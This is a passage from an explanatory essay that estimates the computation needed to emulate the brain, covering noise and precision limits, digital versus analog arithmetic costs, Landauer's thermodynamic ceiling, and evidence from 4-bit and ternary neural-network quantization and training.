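Randomness can also increase a network's power if the rest of the network is reliable. Siegelmann (1999), in *Stochastic Analog Networks and Computational Complexity*, studied networks that combine exact analog neurons with random elements, which work like biased coins. One version has connections that sometimes fail, much as a synapse sometimes releases no transmitter. The table shows what these networks can recognise, in polynomial time for the last two rows:

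| Weights | Without random elements | With random elements |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | Regular languages | Regular languages |
| Fractions | P | BPP/log* |
| Real numbers | P/poly | P/poly |

P contains the languages that an ordinary Turing machine recognises in polynomial time. BPP also allows the machine to flip coins and err with limited probability. The "log*" means that the machine also receives a very short advice string. BPP/log* includes some languages that no ordinary program can recognise.

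The advice comes from the exact probability of the coin. A network can estimate the first digits of that probability by flipping the coin many times and counting the heads. If the probability is a rational number, the class shrinks to BPP, and nobody knows whether BPP is larger than P.

Reading a probability in this way is very slow. Siegelmann proved that the number of bits that can affect a run of T steps grows only with the logarithm of T, so a million steps need about 20 bits, up to a constant factor. In a brain, even ten bits would be hard to extract. Estimating a release probability with a standard error of 1/1,024 can take about 262,000 spike arrivals, or six days at one every two seconds, and the probability would not stay constant for that long.

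These results are consistent with those of Maass and his colleagues, because Siegelmann's networks keep some neurons free of noise. Siegelmann notes that if every neuron fails with the same constant probability, the network can't compute any function whose running time has to grow with input length. Noise from ion channels and transmitter release affects neurons throughout the brain, so nothing suggests the brain has the perfectly reliable parts this extra power requires.

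### Error correction and outside memory

A brain with noisy neurons can still remember things for decades if it corrects errors faster than they build up. Suppose that 101 neurons store the same bit. At each step, every neuron takes the value held by the majority, but has an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. A single neuron would make an error every ten steps on average. The group loses the bit only if at least 51 neurons are wrong at once, which happens about once in 10²⁴ steps, or roughly every 30 trillion years at 1 millisecond per step. The theorem of Maass and Sontag still holds for such a group, but the forgetting it predicts would take far longer than a lifetime. Noise shared between neurons would make the memory much less durable.

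Computations of a fixed length don't necessarily need extra neurons to withstand noise. Maass and Sontag showed that a designer can make any feedforward circuit, in which signals never loop back, as reliable as desired by multiplying all its weights and thresholds by a large enough factor. This pushes each neuron so close to its maximum or minimum output that noise rarely changes the result.

Groups of neurons can also represent graded values. In Maass and Natschläger's *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, the activity of a pool of spiking neurons represents each value, and the unreliability of the synapses may even be useful.

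The assumption that a system has a limited number of states doesn't hold if it can use unlimited outside memory. A person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, because marks on paper are not subject to the noise in neurons. But a computer with an endless supply of disks can do the same, so outside memory doesn't give the brain any power that a digital machine lacks.

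None of these theorems gives an operation count. Those about running time treat two machines as equivalent if one needs no more than some fixed power of the other's time. Under the T³ limit, for example, a network that runs for 1,000 steps could need a circuit with on the order of a billion gates. The number of states doesn't give an operation count either, because it measures memory, not arithmetic. With a fixed number of bits, the leaky integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin–Huxley models are both finite automata, but Hodgkin–Huxley takes about 240 times as many FLOPs to simulate.

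## What each bit of precision costs in digital and analog hardware

Noise limits a neural signal to a finite number of bits, but that number alone doesn't determine how much digital work is needed to process the signal. In digital hardware, doubling the number of bits roughly doubles the work of an addition and quadruples the work of a multiplication. In analog hardware, which represents a number by a continuous voltage or current, each extra bit multiplies the energy needed by about four.

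### Digital arithmetic, gate by gate

A digital chip does arithmetic with logic gates. Each gate performs one bit-operation, such as outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1 (an AND gate). To add two binary numbers, the chip works from right to left, as a person does on paper. The first column needs two gates, one for the sum and one for the carry, together called a half adder. Every later column must also add the carry from the previous column, which takes a five-gate circuit called a full adder. Adding two *b*-bit numbers therefore takes 5b − 3 gates.

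Schoolbook multiplication of two *b*-bit numbers multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, which takes b² AND gates, and then adds the results. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. Extending this layout to *b* bits takes b(b − 2) full adders and *b* half adders, for a total of 6b² − 8b gates, including the AND gates.

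| Bits | Gates to add | Gates to multiply | Transistors to multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 64 | 368 |
| 8 | 37 | 320 | 1,824 |
| 16 | 77 | 1,408 | 8,000 |
| 32 | 157 | 5,888 | 33,408 |

The last column uses Ho and colleagues' figures of 6 transistors for an AND gate, 28 for a full adder and 12 for a half adder. The resulting counts are reasonably close to those of published designs. Carlsmith cites about 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplier and between 21,600 and 32,400 each for three 32-bit multipliers.

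These counts are for integers. Floating-point addition takes more circuitry, because the chip has to line up the two exponents before it can add the significands. *Compound and Parallel Modes of Tropical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives figures for an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process, with energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| 32-bit operation | Energy (pJ) | Chip area (µm²) |
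|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| Integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |

An integer multiplication takes 31 times the energy and 26 times the area of an integer addition, close to the 38-fold difference in gate count. A floating-point addition takes nine times the energy of an integer addition, so the choice of number format can matter as much as the number of bits.

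On real chips, narrower numbers save less than the reduction in multiplier gates. A 4-bit multiplier has a fifth of the gates of an 8-bit one, but in the hardware model of *INT v.s. FP* (2025), going from 8-bit to 4-bit integers cuts energy by only 46% and area by 52%. One reason is that the unit adds its products to a 32-bit running sum, which doesn't shrink with the inputs. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) describes a 4-bit unit that also adds its 16-bit products in 32 bits.

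Moving the numbers takes energy too. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) puts a 16-bit multiply-accumulate at 0.075 picojoules in a 28-nanometre process, while reading one byte from even a very small memory takes about 1 picojoule. The energy to read a weight grows only in proportion to its bit width. Researchers who quantize neural networks often multiply the number of multiply-accumulates by the bit widths of both inputs, but the result does not measure run time or energy, as *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) notes.

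### Why one more analog bit takes four times the energy

Heat makes the charge in any circuit fluctuate. On a capacitor, the resulting voltage noise has a variance of kT/C, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *C* is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt. Each extra bit fits twice as many levels into the same voltage range, so the noise must be half as large and its variance a quarter as large. This requires four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge. In Shannon's formula, each extra bit requires four times the ratio of signal power to noise power, and the circuit's power use rises in proportion to that ratio.

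The increase can be even steeper. Khanna (2019) calculates in lecture notes on circuit design that one fast type of analog-to-digital converter needs eight times the power for each extra bit, because it also needs twice as many comparison circuits.

If the noise has a standard deviation of one level, charging the capacitor takes an energy of kT × 4ᵇ for b bits, whatever the voltage range. At room temperature, this is 0.00027 picojoules for 8 bits and 18 picojoules for 16 bits. For 32 bits it is 0.08 joules, about 20 billion times the energy of the 32-bit floating-point multiplication above. An article in ACM Queue puts the practical limit for analog chips at 18 to 20 bits.

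### Sarpeshkar's case for a mixture

Sarpeshkar, the engineer who budgeted 40 FLOPs for a synapse's response, used this contrast to explain the brain's efficiency. In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), he argued that the most efficient way to compute combines analog and digital computation.

At low precision, analog circuits need far fewer parts than digital ones because they can use the physics of currents to do arithmetic without logic gates. Joining two wires adds their currents, whereas an 8-bit digital adder takes about 200 transistors by the counts above. Multiplying two currents to 8-bit precision takes 4 to 8 transistors, compared with about 3,000 for a digital multiplication.

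Analog hardware loses this advantage at high precision because a single wire carries all the bits of a number. Each extra bit requires reducing the noise on that wire, which quadruples the energy. Digital hardware carries each bit on its own wire, so more precision only requires more wires, each of which still only has to distinguish 0 from 1.

Analog errors also build up over a long computation. A digital gate restores its output to a 0 or 1, but an analog stage passes on the noise it receives and adds its own. If 100 stages add equal and independent noise, the total is ten times as large as after one stage, so a signal with 6.6 bits of effective precision after the first stage would have only 3.3 bits after the last.

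Sarpeshkar's solution is to spread the information over many wires of moderate precision and restore the signals at intervals. Using more wires saves energy on precision, but each wire needs circuitry for restoring its signal and coordinating it with the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wire carrying *b* bits needs 4ᵇ units of energy for precision and another 1,000 units for this circuitry. A 16-bit number could then be divided up as follows:

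| Wires | Bits per wire | Energy for precision | Energy for circuitry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.3 billion | 1,000 | 4.3 billion |
| 2 | 8 | 131,072 | 2,000 | 133,072 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,024 | 4,000 | 5,024 |
| 8 | 2 | 128 | 8,000 | 8,128 |
| 16 | 1 | 64 | 16,000 | 16,064 |

Splitting 16 bits across four wires of 4 bits each uses the least energy. If the circuitry took only 100 units per wire, eight wires of 2 bits each would be best. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) mentions an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers using four interacting analog units, each with 4 bits of precision.

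Sarpeshkar thinks the brain probably mixes analog and digital computation in this way, and that this is an important reason it can run on about 12 watts. Neurons fit this description fairly well, since they add up graded voltages and then send all-or-nothing spikes. But his argument is about what would be efficient, so it can't replace measurements of how precise neurons are.

### Where analog stops being cheaper

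The precision at which digital starts to use less energy than analog depends on how close the analog circuit comes to its thermal minimum. The digital column below scales Murmann's 16-bit figure by the square of the bit width. Energies are in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule).

| Bits | Digital multiply-accumulate | Analog, at the thermal minimum | Analog, at 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
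| 4 | 4.7 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 19 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 12 | 42 | 69 | 6,900 |
| 16 | 75 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |

The crossover is between 11 and 12 bits for an ideal analog circuit, and between 7 and 8 bits for one that uses 100 times as much energy. A hundredfold change in efficiency moves the crossover by only about four bits because analog energy use rises steeply with precision.

Murmann estimates that in neural-network chips, analog can beat digital below about 8 bits but has trouble competing above 6 or 7. In his model, an analog multiply-accumulate uses 3.8 femtojoules at 4 bits and more than 200 beyond 8 bits. Complete digital designs can match the higher figure even with their memory accesses included. At high precision, most of the analog energy goes into converting the results back to digital form. At 4 bits, conversion takes a small share of the energy only if each conversion covers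 the sum of at least a few hundred products.

Sarpeshkar's 2014 paper finds a similar crossover in adders made from genes in a yeast cell. An analog adder needs two genes at any precision, because both can produce the same protein and their outputs add up. A 10-bit digital adder needs 163 protein signals. The analog version uses less energy up to nearly 10 bits and fewer protein molecules up to nearly 8. At 10 bits, either adder would use almost all the cell's energy.

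These figures assume that the digital version represents a 1 with 20,000 molecules. With 2,000, the energy crossover falls to about 7 bits, although the logic becomes less reliable. The crossover is higher for tasks that need fewer analog parts and when feedback corrects analog errors.

### A 5-bit neural operation in digital steps

The best-known synapse measurements give just under 5 bits per synapse. By the gate formulas, adding two 5-bit numbers takes 22 bit-operations, about one seventh of the figure for 32-bit numbers. Multiplying them takes 110, about one fifty-fourth of the 32-bit figure.

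The standard calculation adds the weight to a membrane potential. If the program stores that potential with 16 bits, the adder must be 16 bits wide even if the weight has only 5. The table applies each choice to the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second in the worked case.

| Work at each arrival | Bit-operations | Share of the same work at 32 bits | Bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two 5-bit numbers | 22 | 14% | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |
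| Add a 5-bit weight to a 16-bit voltage | 77 | 49% | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Multiply two 5-bit numbers and add the product to a 16-bit total | 187 | 3% | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 157 | 100% | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers and add the product to a 32-bit total | 6,045 | 100% | 9.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Whether the model uses multiplication affects the bit-operation count more here than the width of its additions. A 5-bit multiplication with a 16-bit running total takes more bit-operations than a 32-bit addition.

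All these rows use integers. If integer energy scales with the number of gates, a 16-bit integer addition takes about 0.05 picojoules in the 45-nanometre process, one eighteenth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point addition. The additions for the worked case's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ arrivals per second would then use as much energy as about 8 × 10¹² 32-bit floating-point additions per second.

### A synapse does only one job

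Critics of this kind of conversion object that equating a synapse with a digital arithmetic unit overstates what the synapse can do. A chip that performs a million FLOP/s can take any two million numbers in its format each second, combine them in pairs, and return a million results with guaranteed accuracy. A synapse receives spikes from one axon, applies one slowly changing weight, and affects one neuron. Similarly, simulating the ripples in a bucket of water might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but nobody could use the bucket to do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of other work.

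This flexibility takes a lot of hardware. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100, an Nvidia graphics processor, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock tick. Even if only a third of those transistors are used for 16-bit FLOPs, that is about ten times the 4,800 they estimate for a 16-bit multiplier alone.

Analog circuits save energy partly by giving up flexibility. Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, describes an analog processor for cochlear implants that uses a twentieth of the power of a conventional design, which digitizes the sound first. The analog processor has 86 adjustable parameters, but it can't run other software. In Murmann's arrays, a small filter might need only 9 of the 1,152 rows and would leave the rest idle.

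Defenders of the conversion reply that a trained neural network makes little use of a chip's flexibility. The network applies the same stored weights repeatedly, and a chip designed for it could do the same arithmetic with fixed circuits. The brain can also adapt its circuits to new tasks as synapses form, disappear and change strength, though much more slowly than a computer can load a new program.

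The objection is correct about equivalence, and it weakens comparisons of efficiency. Sarpeshkar's 2012 figure of about 0.2 femtojoules per FLOP for the brain equals 12 watts divided by his estimate of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Counting one FLOP per arrival instead of his 50 would raise the figure to 10 femtojoules without any change in the brain's biology.

But the objection doesn't change how many FLOP/s would be enough to replace the synapses. A digital operation only has to do everything the synapse does, and it doesn't matter if it can do more. This argument doesn't show, however, that the brain's tasks require all those synaptic operations.

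### The thermodynamic ceiling

Physics sets an upper limit on some kinds of computation, regardless of how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT × ln 2 of energy as heat. An AND gate erases information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which pair it received.

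At body temperature (310 kelvin), Landauer's minimum is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this energy gives at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² because he uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. Multiplying kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm produces that smaller value, so it is probably a slip. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses the larger value but counts only the 3.7 watts it estimates for electrical spiking in the cortex, which lowers the limit to 1.2 × 10²¹.

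To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, we need to know how many bits each FLOP erases. A FLOP combines two *n*-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least *n* bits unless the computer keeps one of the inputs. The intermediate steps erase more. Carlsmith reports an estimate of 8n² erasures for the most efficient of several existing multiplier designs.

| Bits | Ceiling with *n* erasures per FLOP | Ceiling with 8n² erasures per FLOP |
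|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| 32 | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

Other sources assume fewer erasures per FLOP. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) suggests between *n* and *n* log *n*, which is 64 to 384 for a 64-bit FLOP if the logarithm is to base 2. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 128, and calculates that 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need at least 2.37 watts. With 8*n*² erasures per FLOP, the minimum would be about 600 watts, far more than the brain uses.

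Even if we agree on the number of erasures per FLOP, the result is an upper limit only for a computer that performs such FLOPs. The brain may do something else, and erasures don't measure how hard a computation is. For example, multiplying two prime numbers and then recovering them from the product needs no erasure in principle, because each product has only one pair of prime factors. But recovering them could take an enormous number of FLOPs. A computer can also avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

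In Sandberg's example, simulating one Hodgkin–Huxley unit for each of 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the corrected energy figure, a computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could perform only about seven bit erasures per FLOP, too few for 8-bit arithmetic. A detailed enough digital simulation could therefore need more energy than the brain.

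Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that matching the brain's abilities would take more FLOPs than the number of bits the brain erases, mainly because its parts use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Sandberg quotes Karlheinz Meier's estimate that one synaptic transmission uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which at that minimum is enough to erase about 3 million bits. Paul Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's energy supply, to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. Carlsmith calculated that this would limit the brain to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

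Conventional chips will likely stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit, because they need extra energy to switch transistors reliably and to charge wires. Ho and colleagues estimate a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOPs per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors. On 20 watts, such a chip could perform 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1/20,000 of the highest ceiling in the table.

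The brain may also erase far fewer bits than its energy supply allows. Sandberg cites simulations in which a network of simple model neurons lost about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, 10¹¹ neurons would lose about 10¹¹ bits a second, which is one 70-billionth of the ceiling of 7 × 10²¹.

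## What low-precision neural networks show

Measurements of neural noise suggest how many bits a digital copy of a synapse could use, but nobody can run a brain at 4 bits to see whether it still works. Engineers can run that test on artificial neural networks, and have reason to, because lower-precision numbers save memory, time and energy. By 2026 they were training large language models with mostly 4-bit multiplications, which raised the usual measure of error by about 1%. These results measure task performance, so they bear on the task standard for a good conversion but not on the accuracy of a simulated voltage.

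### Rounding a network's weights

Quantization means using few bits to store a network's numbers or compute with them. For example, an artificial neuron might have weights of 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits, a program can store whole numbers from −7 to 7. If each unit stands for 0.1, the program stores the weights as 7, −3, 1 and 0, and reads them back as 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. When all four inputs equal 1, the weighted sum is 0.50 instead of 0.55.

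Ternary weights are much coarser, since each can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. The same neuron might store 1, −1, 0 and 0 with a scale of 0.505, and its weighted sum would then be 0. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and five ternary weights fit into 8 bits because 3⁵ = 243 is less than 2⁸ = 256. The arithmetic is also simpler, because the program adds, subtracts or skips each input instead of multiplying it.

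Networks with binary weights, which can only be +1 or −1, go back to at least 2015, and the BitNet models later made ternary weights popular for language models. Most recent work uses 4 bits, often in Nvidia's NVFP4 format. Its 4 bits hold a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. That range is too narrow for a whole network, so every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, and each full array has a further 32-bit scale. The block scales raise storage to 4.5 bits per number.

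Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Four Over Six*, work through a block that contains 10, 20, 30 and 40. To map the largest number to 6, the scale should be 40/6 = 6.67, but the 8-bit format used for the scale rounds this to 6.5. Dividing by 6.5 gives 1.54, 3.08, 4.62 and 6.15, and the nearest available values are 1.5, 3, 4 and 6. Multiplying back gives 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39, so the 30 is now 13% too small. No value is available between 4 and 6, and they traced much of the damage in real models to numbers that fall in this gap. For each block, they also try a scale that maps the largest number to 4, and keep whichever scale fits better. In this example the second scale is 10, which reproduces all four numbers exactly.

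NVFP4 is coarser than synapses in CA1 appear to be. Its seven nonzero magnitudes cover a 12-fold range in steps of 33% to 100%, while the sizes of CA1 spine heads covered a 60-fold range in steps of 17%. NVFP4's block scales compensate for its narrower range but don't make the steps smaller.

### Converting a finished network

An engineer can quantize a network after training it at high precision, or train it with low-precision numbers from the start. The results can differ a lot, because training can adjust the other weights to make up for rounding errors.

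Cook and colleagues converted six trained language models to NVFP4, including most of their activations, the signals that pass between layers. They measured perplexity, which is 10 if the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. With standard rounding, perplexity on one set of texts rose by 4% to 40%, with no steady trend by model size. Their second scale usually reduced this increase modestly.

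Converting weights to ternary values does more harm. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted a language model with about 4 billion parameters without retraining it. They represented most weights with one ternary value and the few most important weights with two, for an average of 1.641 bits per weight. Average accuracy over ten comparisons fell from 64.5% to 54.7%, and perplexity rose by 30% to 46%, depending on the texts.

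Accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 81.4% on a reading comprehension test, but from 54.0% to 38.6% on a set of hard science questions. Malik and colleagues suspect that coarse rounding damages precisely stored facts more than it damages the use of context, though they tested only one model with one random seed. If the same were true of synapses, the number of bits needed to copy a brain would depend on which abilities the copy has to keep.

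The label "1.58-bit" describes only the converted weights. Malik and colleagues converted 82% of the parameters and left the rest at 16 bits, which alone raises the average to a little over 4 bits per parameter. With scales and other storage data included, the packed file averages 7.6 bits per parameter. The activations also stayed at 16 bits. The software turned the weights back into 16-bit numbers before using them, so a weight can occupy less than 2 bits in memory and still take part in 16-bit arithmetic. The converted model produced text 22% more slowly than the original.

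Researchers have also trained networks with ternary weights. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a 132-million-parameter model trained this way on simple synthetic stories. After training, 60% to 62% of the weights in its middle layers were 0, compared with 45% to 55% in other layers. A weight of 0 needs no arithmetic, so ternary weights could reduce the number of operations as well as their bit width. *Ternix* (2026) goes further than the Qwen3-4B conversion and makes all 427 of the language model's arrays of learned numbers ternary, including those that engineers do not usually convert. The shared scales take 8 bits each. The program regenerates the ternary values after every training update, which suggests that it derives them from more precise values during training.

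### Training with 4-bit multiplications

In each training step, the network first turns its input into a prediction (the forward pass). The program then works out how each weight should change to improve that prediction (the backward pass). Running a trained network takes only the forward pass.

Nvidia's researchers reported the longest public 4-bit training run up to that time in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training and finished slightly more than 1.5% above it. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58%, almost the same as the 8-bit model's 62.62%. It did somewhat worse on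 coding tests, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%.

This took several precautions. The program randomly rounded numbers in the backward pass up or down so that small changes were preserved on average. It also mixed groups of numbers together before rounding so that one very large number didn't make the rest of its block less accurate. It kept 16% of the main layers at 16 bits, and training broke down when the researchers put all of them in 4 bits.

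*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes for training in 4 bits on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. After a trillion tokens, the best recipe's loss was less than 1.2% above that of the 16-bit version for the smaller model, and less than 0.81% above it for the larger. Both runs kept the last 15% of the network at 16 bits. With everything in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens, and then its loss diverged.

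A different format for the scales may remove the need for those exceptions. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) used the scale's sign bit, which would otherwise always be zero, to cover a much wider range. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained smoothly with all 112 eligible internal layers in 4 bits, but they stopped training at 189 billion tokens, before the point where the earlier model failed.

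| Parameters | Training tokens | Main layers above 4 bits | Final loss above the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | 16% | slightly over 1.5% (8-bit comparison) |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 15% | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 15% | under 0.81% |
| 8 billion | 189 billion | none | 1.9% |

The shared block scales are essential. In *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model using 4-bit numbers without block scales became unstable after about 20 billion tokens. With block scales, the same model came within 1.1% of 16-bit training, and a 30-billion-parameter model came within 0.8%.

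Agrusa and colleagues also warn that short tests can mislead, because the ranking of their recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A system that learns for decades might run into problems that a short simulation would miss.

### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Some researchers describe a low-precision network as if it were a smaller network with exact weights. In a formula that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model with *N* parameters at *P* bits performs like one with

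effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a constant that researchers fit to training runs. With an invented γ of 2, a network keeps 63% of its effective parameters at 2 bits, 86% at 4 bits and 98% at 8 bits. On that rule, the worked case's 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 4 bits would be worth about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ exact ones.

Whether this holds seems to depend on how the rounding error behaves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues analyzed a simple linear model mathematically in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026). If the error is the same size for every value, as with integers, it reduces the effective number of parameters. If the error grows in proportion to the value, as with floating point, the effective number of parameters doesn't change. In both cases, rounding makes the training data less useful and adds its own error.

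The CA1 synapses look more like the floating-point case, because small spines matched as closely as large ones in percentage terms. If the theory applied to these synapses, their imprecision would not make them equivalent to a smaller number of exact ones. But the theory is about linear regression, and applying it to synapses is a big step.

In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the two passes separately. They trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens many times, with different 4-bit methods in each pass. The table gives the best result for each combination.

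| Forward pass | Backward pass | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 3.245 | |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 3.255 | 0.32% |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 3.275 | 0.94% |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 3.280 | 1.07% |

Rounding the forward pass did about three times as much harm as rounding the backward pass. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the 1.07% increase in loss, from 3.245 to 3.280, corresponds to a 3.6% increase in perplexity.

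Kim and colleagues then fitted a law to 375 training runs:

loss = (A × (effective parameters)^−α + B × (effective tokens)^−β)^γ + forward error + backward error + E

The part in brackets shrinks as the model and its training data grow. *E* is the loss that would always remain, and the Greek letters and other capitals are constants. The two error terms depend only on how the program rounds in each pass, so a bigger model or more data doesn't reduce them.

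In their example of such an error, the loss is the squared distance between a single weight and its best value, 0.25. The program keeps an exact copy of the weight but has to round it to a whole number before using it. Suppose the copy starts at 0.5, which rounds up to 1. That is 0.75 too high, so the program lowers the copy. The copy now rounds to 0, which is 0.25 too low, so the program raises it by a third as much as it lowered it. After three such increases, the copy is back at 0.5 and the cycle repeats.

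The best whole number is 0, with a loss of 0.0625. But the program is at 1 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 0.1875. Training for longer with smaller steps does not change this average.

Including these errors improved the law's predictions for runs it had not been fitted to. Omitting the forward error tripled the law's average squared prediction error, while omitting the backward error made little difference. The evidence for a lasting error therefore mostly concerns the forward pass.

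The best precision therefore rises with the computing budget. In a small run, the time saved by 4-bit arithmetic can be used to train a larger model or use more data, which more than makes up for the rounding. In a large run, a larger model or more data brings little further improvement, and the fixed error remains. If 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit runs 1.8 times as fast, the law predicts that 8 bits is the better choice for the forward pass from about 10²⁰ FLOPs of training, and for both the forward and backward passes from about 5 × 10²².

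The second threshold is an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute of the largest models behind the law, which had 0.9 billion parameters and were trained on at most 36 billion tokens (about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs). The gaps that Rahimifar and colleagues found shrank as models grew. This fits a law in which part of the penalty shrinks with size, but three models are too few to show whether the rest of the penalty would eventually disappear. The law is still a reason not to assume that the brain's huge number of synapses makes up for coarse weights.

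### Spiking networks with coarse weights

Language models don't use spikes, and they learn by a method that the brain may not use. Simulations of spiking neurons are closer to the biology, though most are far smaller.

In *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?* (2012), Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues tested the synapses of a chip that stores each weight in 4 bits. Each synapse changed strength according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it connected. One simulated neuron received input from ten neurons that tended to fire together and ten that fired independently. Four bits were enough for the synapses to learn to tell the two groups apart. Pfeil and colleagues add that more bits might not help, given the chip's other limitations.

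The individual changes were too small to store in 4 bits. Suppose one pair of spikes should strengthen a synapse by 0.1% of its range. Neighbouring 4-bit values are 6.7% of the range apart, so it takes 67 such pairs to add up to one step. The chip adds up the effects of many pairs in a separate analog circuit and changes the stored weight only when the total passes a threshold. A digital version would need about 7 more bits per synapse to keep that count.

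Other learning tasks give similar answers:

- *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints* found that 4-bit weights limited learning when every change followed a fixed rule, while 6 bits did about as well as continuous weights. Making the changes at random, with suitable odds, brought 4-bit synapses nearly to the same level.
- *An Adaptive STDP Learning Rule for Neuromorphic Systems* reports that 4-bit weights matched finer ones at detecting a pattern of spikes once the learning rule itself changed over the course of training.
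- In *A compound memristive synapse model for statistical learning through STDP*, even synapses with only two states learned recognisable, though noisy, versions of handwritten digits.

In *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) tested whether coarse weights change how a network fires when it isn't learning. They simulated the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with almost 80,000 neurons and about 10,000 synapses on each. The original weights for each type of connection followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean.

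Careless rounding of the weights distorted the network's activity. If the range from five standard deviations below the mean to five above it is split into two equal bins, and each weight is rounded to the center of its bin, the rounded weights lie 2.5 standard deviations from the mean and their standard deviation is 2.5 times too large. Placing them one standard deviation from the mean corrects this. When Dasbach and colleagues preserved the mean and variance in this way, the neurons' firing rates, irregularity and correlations stayed the same. In networks where neurons differed enough in their number of inputs, using a single average weight for each type of connection also preserved these statistics.

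The simulation shows that realistic firing statistics are a weak test of weight precision. The model's weights were random and held nothing that the network had learned, so rounding couldn't erase anything learned. They also varied far less than the 60-fold range of spine sizes in CA1. The result is therefore weak evidence that a synapse needs no bits of its own beyond its type. Dasbach and colleagues note that a network's task performance and its dynamics generally don't predict each other.

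### From 4-bit networks to bits per synaptic operation

The best argument for applying these results to the brain is that they cover demanding tasks. A network can write code and answer science questions with most of its weights at 4 bits, so the tasks themselves don't require every connection to be precise. This makes 4 or 5 bits a plausible width for most stored synaptic weights, in line with the 4.1 to 4.7 bits measured in CA1. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since chip designers favour widths that are powers of two. Some parts of the brain might need more bits, as the last layers of the language models did. If 15% of the weights use 16 bits and the rest use NVFP4, the average is 6.2 bits per weight.

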